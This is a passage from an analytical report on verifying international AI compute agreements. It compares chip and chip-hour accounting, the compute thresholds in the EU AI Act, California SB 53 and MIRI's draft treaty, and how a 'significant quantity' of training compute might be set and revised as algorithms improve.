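The tools for flow accounting are less advanced. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed 20 mechanisms and found that cloud companies' billing records and coarse power metering were ready for use. Billing records show how many chip-hours each customer rented, but they don't cover companies' use of their own chips. A tamper-resistant meter inside the chip would close that gap. Ansari cites an estimate that developing one would take 18 months to 4 years, and that it would take another 4 years for enough chips to have it. The H100 already has counters for its operations, but Nvidia designed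 them to find faults, and software can access them too easily for inspectors to rely on them. The European Union, the United States and Britain have all relied on compute figures that companies report themselves, with no independent technical check.

### Quotas on stocks

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule on the "diffusion" of AI chips, which Liberal.gr describes as a tiered system for countries' access to American chips. Close allies could buy freely, while countries in the middle tier could import only a limited amount of computing power. The Trump administration withdrew the rule within months, as TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs* noted.

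A quota of this kind limits how many chips a country has, and therefore how much computation it can do in a year. A country with a quota of 20,000 H100s could perform at most 2.5×10^26 FLOP a year at 40% utilization. Officials could enforce that limit without knowing what the chips computed. But the country could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in less than five months, so a quota large enough for ordinary business may still allow the run that an agreement is meant to prevent.

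Quotas also need a common unit, because chips differ so much in capacity. In the Supermicro case, about 80,000 chips had the capacity of 141,000 H100s. Customers can also use chips in another country without moving them. American rules generally permit Chinese customers to rent chips in data centres abroad, and Epoch AI's smuggling figures leave these chips out.

A later American draft, which was not final, again set its thresholds by the number of chips. Gamereactor's *U.S legislation to force foreign investment when purchasing AI chips* relayed a Reuters report in March 2026 that orders above 100,000 chips would need assurances from the buyer's government. Buyers of 200,000 or more would have to invest in American data centres or give security guarantees, and let export-control officers into the sites.

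### What the inspected party would have to reveal

For stock accounting, the inspected party has to disclose where its data centres are and how many chips each one holds, then let inspectors count the chips or let the chips respond to location checks. States have made more sensitive disclosures before. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, points out that nearly all states agreed to disclose the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. A rival could use a list of data centres to choose targets in a war, but not to build a better model.

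Flow accounting requires much more. Under the scheme by Baker and colleagues, a company would declare its model weights, its training code, and its training and usage data, which make up most of an AI company's value. To keep these secret, the checks would run on small computing clusters that both sides had helped to secure, and the clusters could release as little as a yes-or-no answer. Inspectors would read the power meters on site while the owner watched, as the IAEA does with its own instruments. Somebody would still have to build these clusters and test whether they are secure against a hostile state.

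Companies that use AI chips often don't own them. OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), but it owns very few of them and rents the rest from cloud companies. Those companies could complete a stock declaration without OpenAI. For flow accounting, the inspectorate would need information from both, because the cloud companies know how many hours they rented out and OpenAI knows what it did with them.

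The information an agreement must require depends on its rule. Baker and colleagues note that to verify a cap on the number of chips a country may own, inspectors need only the declarations of ownership and a search for hidden clusters. To verify that nobody carried out an undeclared training run, they also need the flow balance. Governments could start by counting chips and add the flow balance later, provided they accept that until then inspectors could tell how much a country was able to compute but not what it had computed. Baker's nuclear history shows that the strongest inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones, and the IAEA itself began with research reactors before it covered all of a state's nuclear facilities.

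## Thresholds on cluster capacity and on cumulative training compute

An agreement that counts both chips and chip-time can set its limit on either. A capacity threshold applies to any cluster that can compute faster than a stated speed, in FLOP/s, whatever its owner uses it for. A cumulative threshold applies to a model once its developer has used more than a stated amount of compute, in FLOP, to train it. The European Union and California have put cumulative thresholds into law. Capacity thresholds have been used less. An American executive order contained one for less than fifteen months, and a research institute has put a much lower one into a draft agreement.

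### Cumulative thresholds in law

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act concerns general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. If training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total, the law presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities". The provider, usually the company that developed the model, must then evaluate it for serious risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The Act does not ban such models. The reference cluster would pass 10^25 FLOP in about three days.

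The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out what belongs in the total:

| Counts | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, the first large run on general data | Tests that do not improve the model |
| Fine-tuning and other later training by the provider | Exploratory research and failed experiments |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
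| Training any existing weights that the developer merges into the model or starts from | Training a "parent" model whose outputs the new model learns to imitate (distillation) |
| | Training auxiliary models, such as one that scores answers |
| | Operations that chips repeat to save memory |

Compute generally counts toward the legal total if it contributed to what the model can do, but not if it only taught the developer's staff something. This distinction is sensible for a regulator but hard for an inspector to apply, because a failed experiment uses the same chips and arithmetic as a successful one, and only the developer knows what happened to the results. A meter inside the chip would also record repeated operations, which the legal total excludes, so its reading would be too high.

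Providers can calculate the total from chips, time, peak speed and utilization, using the earlier formula. For many language models, they can instead multiply six by the number of parameters (the model's weights) and the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. For example, training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes about 7.5×10^22 FLOP. This method avoids the uncertainty about utilization, but an outsider would have to trust the developer's figures for parameters and tokens.

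The European Commission accepts any estimate that the provider believes is accurate to within 30%. A model reported at 9×10^24 FLOP could therefore have used 1.17×10^25 FLOP without anyone having misreported it. A regulator who wanted to be sure that a model was below the threshold could accept only estimates up to about 7.7×10^24 FLOP.

Providers should make their first estimate before pre-training starts, and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold. They may argue that the model is not among the most advanced, but they must prove it, and their duties continue in the meantime. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. The Commission's guidelines provide for fines from August 2026, though only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act.

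California's threshold is ten times higher. The law's text in AGORA's database of AI legislation, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modifications by the developer. The law applies once a developer starts training a model and intends to use that much compute. The developer must publish a report when it releases the model and notify the state of critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties.

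SB 53 has no error margin and no list of what to exclude, so it leaves open whether synthetic data counts. It requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027. The department must consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered. This is hard when the test is a total in a company's own records.

### Capacity thresholds

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, set thresholds on both training compute and cluster capacity. It directed the Commerce Department to make companies report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and to report the location and total computing power of large clusters. A cluster qualified if its machines were in a single data centre, had network connections faster than 100 Gbit/s, and could theoretically perform 10^20 operations per second for AI training. These thresholds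 were to apply until the department set its own. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The reference cluster has a peak speed of 9.9×10^19 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, just under that threshold. An H100 runs about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise, so the same cluster would be far over the threshold in that format. The order did not specify a number format.

The much lower threshold comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organization that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would require the parties to place every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents in a declared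 and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s have a combined 16-bit speed of about 1.6×10^16 FLOP/s, roughly 1/6,000 of Biden's threshold.

The draft avoids the problem of number formats by multiplying a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it operates on. An H100 performs 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a score of 990 × 16, or 15,840. At 8 bits it performs twice as many operations on numbers half as long, so the score is the same.

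Chips count as one cluster under the draft if they meet any of three tests:

- they are at the same physical location;
- the links between their servers carry more than 25 Gbit/s in total;
- somebody has networked them to work on a job together.

Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building would therefore be a covered cluster even if no cable connected them. Scher and colleagues chose 25 Gbit/s because it is faster than internet connections outside data centres, so that hobbyists would not create a cluster by accident. An inspector can apply the first two tests by looking at the equipment. The third also covers chips with slow connections, which matters for training spread over many sites. To apply it, an inspector has to find out what the chips are doing.

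The parties would have 120 days to declare their clusters, and would then update the register at least every 90 days. They would give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips. The draft also forbids splitting a cluster so that it falls below the threshold, or rotating unmonitored chips among sites to evade monitoring.

In the monitored facilities, training runs above 10^22 FLOP would need approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. The draft would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP, or above 10^23 FLOP for post-training, which means any further training of an existing model.

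### How run length connects the two

A slow cluster can reach any total if it runs for long enough. Scher and colleagues calculate how long 16 H100s would take with 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilization:

**16 × 1.98×10^15 × 0.5 ≈ 1.6×10^16 FLOP/s**

At that speed, the chips would reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years. With 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilization, as in the reference cluster, the same chips would need 18 days and five years. (The draft counts every 8-bit operation in full, so switching to 8-bit arithmetic does not lower a run's total.)

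A capacity threshold can therefore enforce a limit on training compute only if the inspectors assume a maximum length of run:

**largest safe cluster = compute limit ÷ (speed per chip × utilization × longest run)**

The table shows how many H100s would reach each limit, using the 8-bit speed and 50% utilization.

| Longest run | Limit of 10^24 FLOP | Limit of 10^25 FLOP | Limit of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
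| 90 days | 130 | 1,300 | 13,000 |
| 1 year | 32 | 320 | 3,200 |
| 2 years | 16 | 160 | 1,600 |
| 4 years | 8 | 80 | 800 |

Scher and colleagues describe a prohibited run on unmonitored chips as "somewhat impractical". A two-year run seems doubtful partly because training methods improve. The draft cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. A violator who waited a year would then need only a third as much compute and could finish in another eight months, four months earlier than by starting at once. At that rate, some delay saves time on any run that would take longer than about eleven months, provided the violator can't switch to better methods partway through.

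But the draft would also restrict research into better methods. If those restrictions worked, a violator would gain nothing by waiting for better methods, and a two-year run would make more sense than it does today. If they failed, the most capable model that 16 chips could produce would improve every year. Either way, the assumed run length needs regular review, and the draft's technical body could lower the threshold, for instance to 8 H100-equivalents.

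The capacity threshold is much less suited to the limit on post-training. At the same speed, 16 unmonitored H100s would reach 10^23 FLOP in 73 days. The draft's capacity threshold would have to fall to one or two chips for that to take two years. In practice, the ban on large modifications of existing models would have to rely on whistleblowers, intelligence and the law.

### What inspectors can check

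Other governments can look for undeclared clusters without the host's permission. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists satellite and infrared images, electricity consumption, customs records and large payments among the possible signs. Some of these signs appear before the cluster is switched on, so inspectors could act before anyone trained a forbidden model.

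Scher and colleagues think that data centres with 100,000 H100-equivalents are easy to find and that those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect searches to become quite difficult below 100. A ban on training runs above 10^26 FLOP, with runs limited to one year, would require inspectors to find clusters of 3,200 chips, which may be feasible. For a ban at 10^24 FLOP, they would need to find clusters of 32 chips, and satellites would not help. The draft relies instead on sales records, compulsory reporting, interviews with technicians and police powers, all of which require an honest government in the country being inspected.

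To find an unauthorized run in a known data centre, inspectors need access to it and, Wasil and colleagues think, probably chips that log their own activity. A breach is also harder to predict, because on its tenth day a run that will stop below the compute limit can look exactly like one that will exceed it. Only the developer's plans show the difference. The EU requires developers to forecast a run's total compute, which works if the developer intends to comply.

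A cumulative threshold is nevertheless closer to what worries governments. A capacity threshold also covers a fast cluster that forecasts the weather, which harms nobody. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models by their capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict those before training, so they use compute as a substitute.

### What belongs to one run

Suppose a developer trains a model with 6×10^24 FLOP in March, stops, and adds another 6×10^24 in September. The European Commission treats everything the provider does to a model after pre-training starts, even after release, as part of the same model's life. The total is therefore 1.2×10^25 FLOP, and the provider must notify the Commission. SB 53 also adds later training to the original run. The MIRI draft limits each run separately but does not define when a resumed run counts as a new one. If inspectors treated the second session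 as post-training, the stricter limit of 10^23 FLOP would apply.

A threshold on cumulative training compute is easier to write into law than to verify. Inspectors have to establish, for example, that a model trained in September started from weights saved in March. They could require every declaration to include a cryptographic fingerprint of the starting weights and to state how much compute was already used to train them. A capacity threshold needs none of this, because it covers a cluster whether or not the cluster is running.

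#### A change of owner

A sale between the two sessions is harder to deal with. If company A runs the March session and sells the weights to company B, which runs the second, the EU's guidelines still appear to count the full total. They include the compute used to produce any existing weights that a developer starts from, so A's 6×10^24 is added to B's own compute.

California's wording is less clear. If each company uses 6×10^25 FLOP, the total is 1.2×10^26 and the result is a frontier model. But AGORA's text defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. This could mean that B's total includes the original run, or that neither company has used enough, in which case the model would be covered but nobody would have duties for it. An international agreement could avoid this by attaching the total to the weights instead of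 the company.

#### Fine-tuning someone else's model

The European Commission regards a company that modifies another company's model as the model's provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. This avoids treating every company that adapts a model as the developer of a frontier system. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant threshold, which for the most capable models is about 3.3×10^24 FLOP. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, most fine-tuning stays below this level.

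The Commission chose a relative limit because the same change takes more compute on a larger model. The allowance therefore grows with the model. A company could stay under the limit while using almost 10^26 FLOP to modify a model that took 3×10^26 FLOP to train. That is nearly ten times the compute that would bring a new model under Article 51.

The rules also seem to leave a gap just below the threshold. If A trains a model with 9×10^24 FLOP and B adds 2×10^24, the total is 1.1×10^25, but neither would have to notify the Commission, because A stayed under 10^25 and B added only 22%, less than one third. The Commission describes the one-third rule as indicative and could still designate the model, so the gap is tolerable in a law on market access. It would be more serious in an agreement meant to detect every large training run.

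The MIRI draft instead sets an absolute limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training. According to Scher and colleagues, between 50 and 100 models had already used more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and many had weights that anyone could download. They think it is infeasible to stop people using those models but feasible to prevent large modifications. The 73-day calculation suggests that they are optimistic about preventing such modifications by anyone who owns 16 chips.

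#### Synthetic data

Developers increasingly train models on text generated by other models, and generating that text can take more compute than the training. Suppose a developer uses a model with 100 billion parameters to generate 10 trillion tokens, keeps the best tenth, and trains a new model of the same size on it. Generating the text takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 2×10^24 FLOP. Training on the trillion tokens kept takes about six operations per parameter per token, or 6×10^23 FLOP. The EU's total would be 2.6×10^24 FLOP, because it includes the compute used to generate all the text, even the rejected part. The MIRI draft's total would be only 6×10^23 FLOP, because the draft defines a training run as a process that adjusts a model's parameters, and generating text does not adjust them.

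Counting the compute used to generate training data fits the purpose of a threshold better, but it is hard for inspectors to verify. A cluster does the same work whether it generates training data or answers to customers' questions, so inspectors would have to trace where the text goes. The MIRI draft would at least let them see the training data for every run above 10^22 FLOP and ask where it came from. A capacity threshold would cover a large enough cluster in either case.

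#### Chips added later

A developer can also enlarge a cluster in the middle of a run. The European Commission has providers calculate compute separately for each period with a constant number of chips, then add the results. A run that uses 1,000 H100s for 30 days and 3,000 for the next 60 takes 210,000 chip-days, or 7.2×10^24 FLOP at 40% utilization. If the developer keeps the 3,000 chips running for another 30 days, the total rises to 1.03×10^25 FLOP, above the 10^25 threshold. Providers whose first estimate was below the threshold therefore have to keep monitoring their compute.

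A group violates a capacity threshold when it adds enough chips to cross it. If a group with 12 H100s buys eight more, it has formed a covered cluster, but inspectors may not know, and there may be no record of what the first 12 computed. Scher and colleagues propose that governments make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent. They do not require a registry of single chips, because they expect few to remain outside declared clusters. The smuggling estimates described earlier give some reason to doubt this, since dealers sold many of the smuggled chips in small lots.

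### Using both, and what lawful users pay

It makes sense to combine the two thresholds because they have different weaknesses. The owner of a large declared cluster could train anything on it if there were only a capacity threshold. With only a cumulative threshold, inspectors would have no list of places where a forbidden run might happen. Executive Order 14110 used both to collect information. In the MIRI draft, the capacity threshold is meant to make forbidden runs impractically slow outside the monitored facilities, and the limits on training compute restrict what may be trained inside them.

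Combining the two thresholds reduces the number of sites where inspectors need records, provided that clusters above the capacity threshold are large enough to find. Inspectors still need records at each declared site to add up the compute used there.

A capacity threshold burdens lawful users whether or not they train AI models. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, more than nearly all hobbyists can afford, but MIRI's *Summary* compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. A laboratory with 24 H100s would have to declare them and might have to move them to a larger facility and work remotely. Scher and colleagues consider this acceptable because many people already rent computers in the cloud. The laboratory also could not throw away a broken chip without supervision, and a facility would have to shut down if inspectors could not verify what its chips were doing.

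Such a laboratory would take much longer to reach a threshold on cumulative training compute. With 24 H100s at 40% utilization, it would need more than 30 years to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. MIRI cites an estimate that only about 30 models had passed that level by 2025, so only a small number of companies have to estimate their training compute and complete the paperwork, and most of them already track their compute.

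That advantage depends on a high threshold and light duties. The MIRI draft would regulate training runs above 10^22 FLOP, which 16 chips could reach in about a week. Anyone planning such a run would have to show inspectors all the training code and data, use only approved techniques and wait for written permission from both governments' representatives. The draft's technical body could exempt activities it considered safe, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, but either government could veto an exemption.

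## How much compute should count as significant

The limits in current laws and draft agreements range from 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP, and nobody has derived them from a definition like that of the nuclear significant quantity (SQ). By analogy, an SQ for compute would be the approximate amount of training compute for which the possibility of reaching a named capability cannot be excluded. To calculate it, governments would have to name the capability, find the least compute that reaches it with known methods, allow for losses, and revise the result as methods improve.

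Suppose they want to detect any secret attempt to match a certain model, which its developer trained from scratch with 10^25 FLOP.

### Naming the capability

The experts who set the nuclear values knew what they wanted to prevent, because bombs already existed. Governments have not agreed on what they want to prevent with AI. In *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper, Barnett (2026) calls a model catastrophically dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe directly, substantially help develop a model that could, or be modified into either kind of model. MIRI's draft agreement aims to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

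Nobody knows how much compute it would take to reach a capability that no model has yet shown, so such a capability is hard to use as a threshold. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* acknowledges this for both superintelligence and an automated AI researcher. Scaling laws, the formulas companies use to predict the performance of large models from small ones, are of limited help. They predict how well a model guesses text, which is a poor guide to how dangerous it is, and they assume that algorithms and data stay the same.

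Governments could instead name a capability that already exists, as in the example, since analysts can estimate how much compute an existing model took to train. They would then set the limit low enough to prevent anyone from training a better one. This would also forbid many harmless improvements. MIRI would rather prevent only unacceptably dangerous AI, but it can't tell how far above today's models the danger begins, so it recommends keeping new models below the present frontier. Under an agreement that only requires notice of large training runs, like the one Daley describes, governments could choose a model at the frontier, because the purpose is to warn each side that the other may be about to gain a lead.

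### The least compute that could reach it

The developer in the example used 10^25 FLOP, but another might need much less. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that the compute needed for the same capability differed by a factor of up to 61 between developers. If the developer in the example were the least efficient in that range, the most efficient could match its model with about 1.6×10^23 FLOP. The SQ should be based on the most efficient developer, because it is defined by what cannot be excluded.

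Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, offer a way to estimate this minimum. They collected scores on six benchmarks, or standard tests, for about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026. For each amount of pre-training compute, they estimated a score that only the best models reached. An inspectorate could read this curve in reverse to find the smallest amount of compute with which any developer is likely to reach a given score. Curves fitted to older models also fit newer ones well on four of the six tests. In mathematics, the attainable score for the same compute kept rising, so an SQ based on the older curve would have been too high.

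This method depends on models that outsiders can test. A government working with a leading company might know a technique that needs less compute and that the inspectorate has never seen. To allow for this, the inspectorate could divide its estimate by a safety margin. A margin of ten would reduce the SQ in the example to 10^24 FLOP. A lower limit would catch more violations, but it would also raise more false alarms, because less efficient developers using the same compute may produce models far too weak to matter.

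### Allowing for losses

Just as a bomb-maker loses material in processing, a developer uses compute on experiments and failed runs that never become part of the finished model. According to a March 2026 headline in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, final training runs account for less than half of companies' spending on R&D compute. If cost is proportional to compute and the final run in the example took 10^25 FLOP, the whole project would have taken more than 2×10^25 FLOP.

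Raising the SQ to that level would be risky, because a violator who copies a published method can skip most of the experiments, and a careful one might complete the final run at the first attempt. Cochran and Paine objected to the nuclear allowance on similar grounds. For compute, the cautious allowance is zero. A violator who does need experiments would then have to hide more than one SQ, which would make detection more likely.

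### How fast the number shrinks

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. If the requirement falls by a factor *r* each year, then after *t* years

**new SQ = original SQ ÷ r^t**

For a capability that costs 10^25 FLOP today, this gives:

| Yearly reduction | After 1 year (FLOP) | After 2 years (FLOP) | After 3 years (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3.3×10^24 | 1.1×10^24 | 3.7×10^23 |
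| 6× | 1.7×10^24 | 2.8×10^23 | 4.6×10^22 |
| 10× | 1.0×10^24 | 1.0×10^23 | 1.0×10^22 |
| 20× | 5.0×10^23 | 2.5×10^22 | 1.3×10^21 |

After three years at 3× a year, the reference cluster could do the work in about two and a half hours. At 6× a year, sixteen H100s could do it in about a month, using 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilization.

#### Competing estimates of the rate

The usual figure of 3× a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which covers 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and only pre-training. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) restates the result as a halving of the compute needed for a fixed performance every 8.4 months, which is 2.7× a year. It also cites an estimate of 3.2× a year, based on the falling price of running models after adjusting for cheaper hardware.

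Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability score *C* and related it to training compute *F*:

**C = k × ln F + b**

Here *k* measures how much a model gains from more compute, and *b* measures the quality of its algorithms and data. They estimated *k* from three families of Llama models, Meta's openly available language models, because the models within each family differ in size but share the same training method. The average *k* was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. This result depends heavily on *k*, and the factor is 4 if *k* is estimated from Llama 2 alone and 20 if it is estimated from Llama 3.1 alone.

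MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated algorithmic progress more directly. For each of several scores on a widely used index, it took the models that had reached that score with less compute than any earlier model and fitted a line to their compute and release dates. The compute needed to reach a score fell by a median of 16× a year and a weighted average of about 60×. Estimates for individual scores ranged from 2× to about 30,000× a year, which lowers confidence in both figures.

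Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviewed these and other estimates, found the evidence "pretty shoddy", and gave a best guess of 10×.

| Source | Central estimate per year | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | about 3× | 1.8–6.3× (95%), or 1.5–64× with updated data |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 1–50× across model families |
| Epoch AI | 10× | 2–50× (80%) |
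| MIRI, overall expectation | 20× | 2–200× (80%) |

The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. MIRI measured catch-up, which is how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls once somebody has reached it. Other studies try to measure how much the most advanced models would improve from better algorithms alone. An SQ should use the catch-up rate, because a violator can copy what others have already shown to work.

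Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind and a co-author of the 6× estimate, criticized MIRI's method as unreliable but agreed that 3× is too low for catch-up. In the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, he predicted that within a year somebody would reach about the same score as DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp with 3×10^23 FLOP. That Chinese model, released in September 2025, had taken an estimated 3.8×10^24 FLOP to train, nearly 13× as much. He also thought such scores would overstate real progress, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to the tests. The dispute over method therefore matters less for an SQ than it first appears, since even Shah expected the compute needed to reach a given score to fall by about a factor of ten in one year.

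#### Whether small runs benefit as much

These rates come from a period when training runs were growing quickly, and some improvements save more compute in larger runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a modest level of performance, but 29 times less to reach a more demanding one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that if all progress depended on scale in this way, capabilities would eventually stop improving once training compute stopped growing. Extrapolating from past rates could therefore make an SQ shrink too fast.

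That would reassure an inspectorate worried about small hidden clusters, but the evidence is mixed. The transformer experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, far less than any run an agreement would cover. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* allows that researchers limited to small runs might find methods suited to small runs. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* found the largest savings below the frontier, where the compute needed for modest capabilities fell by a factor of up to 8,000 over the period it studied. An inspectorate should not assume the SQ will stay constant just because a violator has few chips.

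#### Keeping the SQ up to date

The IAEA has used the same nuclear SQs since the late 1970s. They may be too high, but the physics of a bomb has not changed. An SQ for compute could be out of date within a year, sometimes without warning. Scher and colleagues point out that the transformer alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold, roughly as much as two years of ordinary progress.

MIRI's draft lets a technical body revise the limits, subject to a veto by the United States or China. The body's head can make emergency changes that last up to 30 days, and a conference reviews the whole agreement every three years. If nobody changed a limit before the first review, it would be 27 times too high by then if methods improved at 3× a year, or 216 times too high at 6×. An agreement could instead lower the limit automatically every year unless both governments agreed to keep it, so that a veto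 could not preserve an outdated limit.

A more serious objection is that a correct SQ may soon become too small for inspectors to verify. If the draft's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents for an unmonitored cluster fell threefold a year to keep up with progress, it would be below a single chip within three years. The compute used in the largest runs has been growing about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). If both trends continued, the ratio of the largest declared runs to the amount a violator needed to hide would grow about 15-fold each year.

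MIRI would address this through the draft's restrictions on research. Barnett thinks governments would need some restrictions of this kind to hold back AI development for more than a few months. He suggests tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly, which could work because few people can advance the most capable models. It would work much less well if AI systems could do the research themselves.

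### Starting from somebody else's model

Nuclear safeguards set a lower significant quantity (SQ) for highly enriched uranium than for low-enriched uranium, because a state with highly enriched uranium has already done most of the enrichment needed for a weapon. By the same reasoning, the SQ for compute should be lower when a violator starts with an existing AI model.

A violator can use distillation to train a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of the capabilities of the older model BERT but took 3% as much compute to train, not counting the compute used to train BERT itself. With the same reduction, the violator in the example would need 3×10^23 FLOP instead of 10^25, but one small model is weak evidence about much larger ones. Distillation also mainly helps a violator catch up with the stronger model, and does not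 by itself let the violator overtake it.

A violator could also start from open weights, which anyone can download. Epoch AI cites an earlier study in which individual post-training techniques usually improved a model as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would have. A technique worth a factor of ten could bring an open-weight model trained with 10^24 FLOP up to the level of the model in the example, and the violator would need compute only for the post-training.

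An agreement could therefore set a graded SQ. The values below are illustrative:

| What the violator starts with | SQ in the example (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Only data and published methods | 10^25 | Cost of the original run |
| Open weights that are somewhat weaker | 10^24 | One-tenth, the ratio in MIRI's draft |
| Access to a stronger model's outputs | 3×10^23 | The saving for DistilBERT |
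| Weights that already have the capability | 0 | No training needed |

If a violator already has weights with the dangerous capability, an SQ for training compute is useless. Inspectors would have to monitor the chips that run the model, which is much harder. According to Barnett, a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on a few, and the weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

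The grades would be most useful for declared runs. Inspectors who can verify the starting weights and training data can apply the matching limit, so a laboratory that trains from scratch would not have to meet a limit meant for people who modify powerful models. In a hidden cluster, inspectors can't see the starting point, so they have to assume the best one that the violator could plausibly obtain. A single limit can cover hidden clusters, but it has to be the lowest that applies. The release of a strong open model would lower that limit immediately, even if algorithms had not improved.

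### The bands in MIRI's draft

The table compares the three limits in MIRI's draft with other limits and with estimates for actual models. The times assume 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilization.

| Limit or model | Training compute (FLOP) | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring begins | 10^22 | 7 days |
| Ban on post-training | 10^23 | 73 days |
| Ban on all training | 10^24 | 2 years |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4×10^24 | 8 years |
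| gpt-oss-120B | 5×10^24 | 10 years |
| EU threshold | 10^25 | 20 years |
| California threshold | 10^26 | 200 years |
| Largest runs, by one estimate | 5×10^26 | 1,000 years |

DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, were close to the frontier in 2025. The draft would let people keep using such models and modify them within the limit on post-training, but not train new ones of that size. MIRI estimates that a run at the limit of 10^24 FLOP would cost around a million dollars.

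MIRI describes its numbers as a gamble. It would ban training above 10^24, betting that nobody can train a superintelligence below that limit using the algorithms and data available when the agreement begins. Between 10^22 and 10^24, inspectors would check that developers use only approved methods. Nobody would check training below 10^22, so MIRI is also betting that even new methods developed in secret could not produce a superintelligence with that little compute. It set this lower limit high enough that hobbyists would not exceed it by accident. It also expected the agreement to take one or two years to come into force, and models trained with a given amount of compute to become more capable in that time.

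MIRI argues that uncertainty calls for low limits, just as a driver who knows there is a cliff somewhere ahead in the fog should brake. It did not consider the frontier models of the time dangerous in the relevant sense, but thought they might be close. AI companies had begun to say they could not rule out their models substantially helping novices develop biological or chemical weapons, and OpenAI was aiming to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

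#### The objection that the limits are too low

In an online discussion of the draft, one reader calculated that a cluster of 16 H100s would need almost 2,000 years to match the largest training runs, which he put at 5×10^26 FLOP. Since those runs had not caused a catastrophe, he thought the draft could safely allow larger unmonitored clusters. He suggested a limit of 64 H100s, which would need about 50 years to match the largest models if methods became ten times more efficient.

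A member of MIRI's team replied that most of the disagreement came from the target, because the draft is meant to prevent runs of 10^24 FLOP, not 5×10^26. He also recommended counting the H100's faster 8-bit speed, which cuts the 2,000 years to about 1,000.

The reply explains the arithmetic but not why the target should be 10^24. Algorithmic progress is a better reason for choosing it. If algorithms became 3× more efficient each year, work that takes 5×10^26 FLOP today would take 10^24 in less than six years. At 10× a year, it would take less than three. The reader's allowance for a single tenfold improvement over the life of the agreement would be used up in about two years at 3×. But if the draft's research restrictions worked, the improvement would mostly stop, and 16 chips would remain far too slow to match today's largest models. The low limits therefore make the most sense to someone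 who expects those restrictions to work only partly.

Another reader raised the problem of enforcement. He thought 10^20 FLOP might be enough for superintelligence, in which case a single H100 could do the work in little more than a day and no agreement could prevent it. He concluded that governments should not rely on a plan that requires them to enforce such a limit. MIRI gave ease of monitoring little weight when it chose its limits, and it admits that even a cluster of 16 H100s probably can't be monitored reliably. Its bands are closer to a judgement of what would be safe than to an SQ in the IAEA's sense, which has to support a claim that inspectors can test. A government that signed the draft would also need to know the smallest run that inspectors could find.

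### Reinforcement learning and inference

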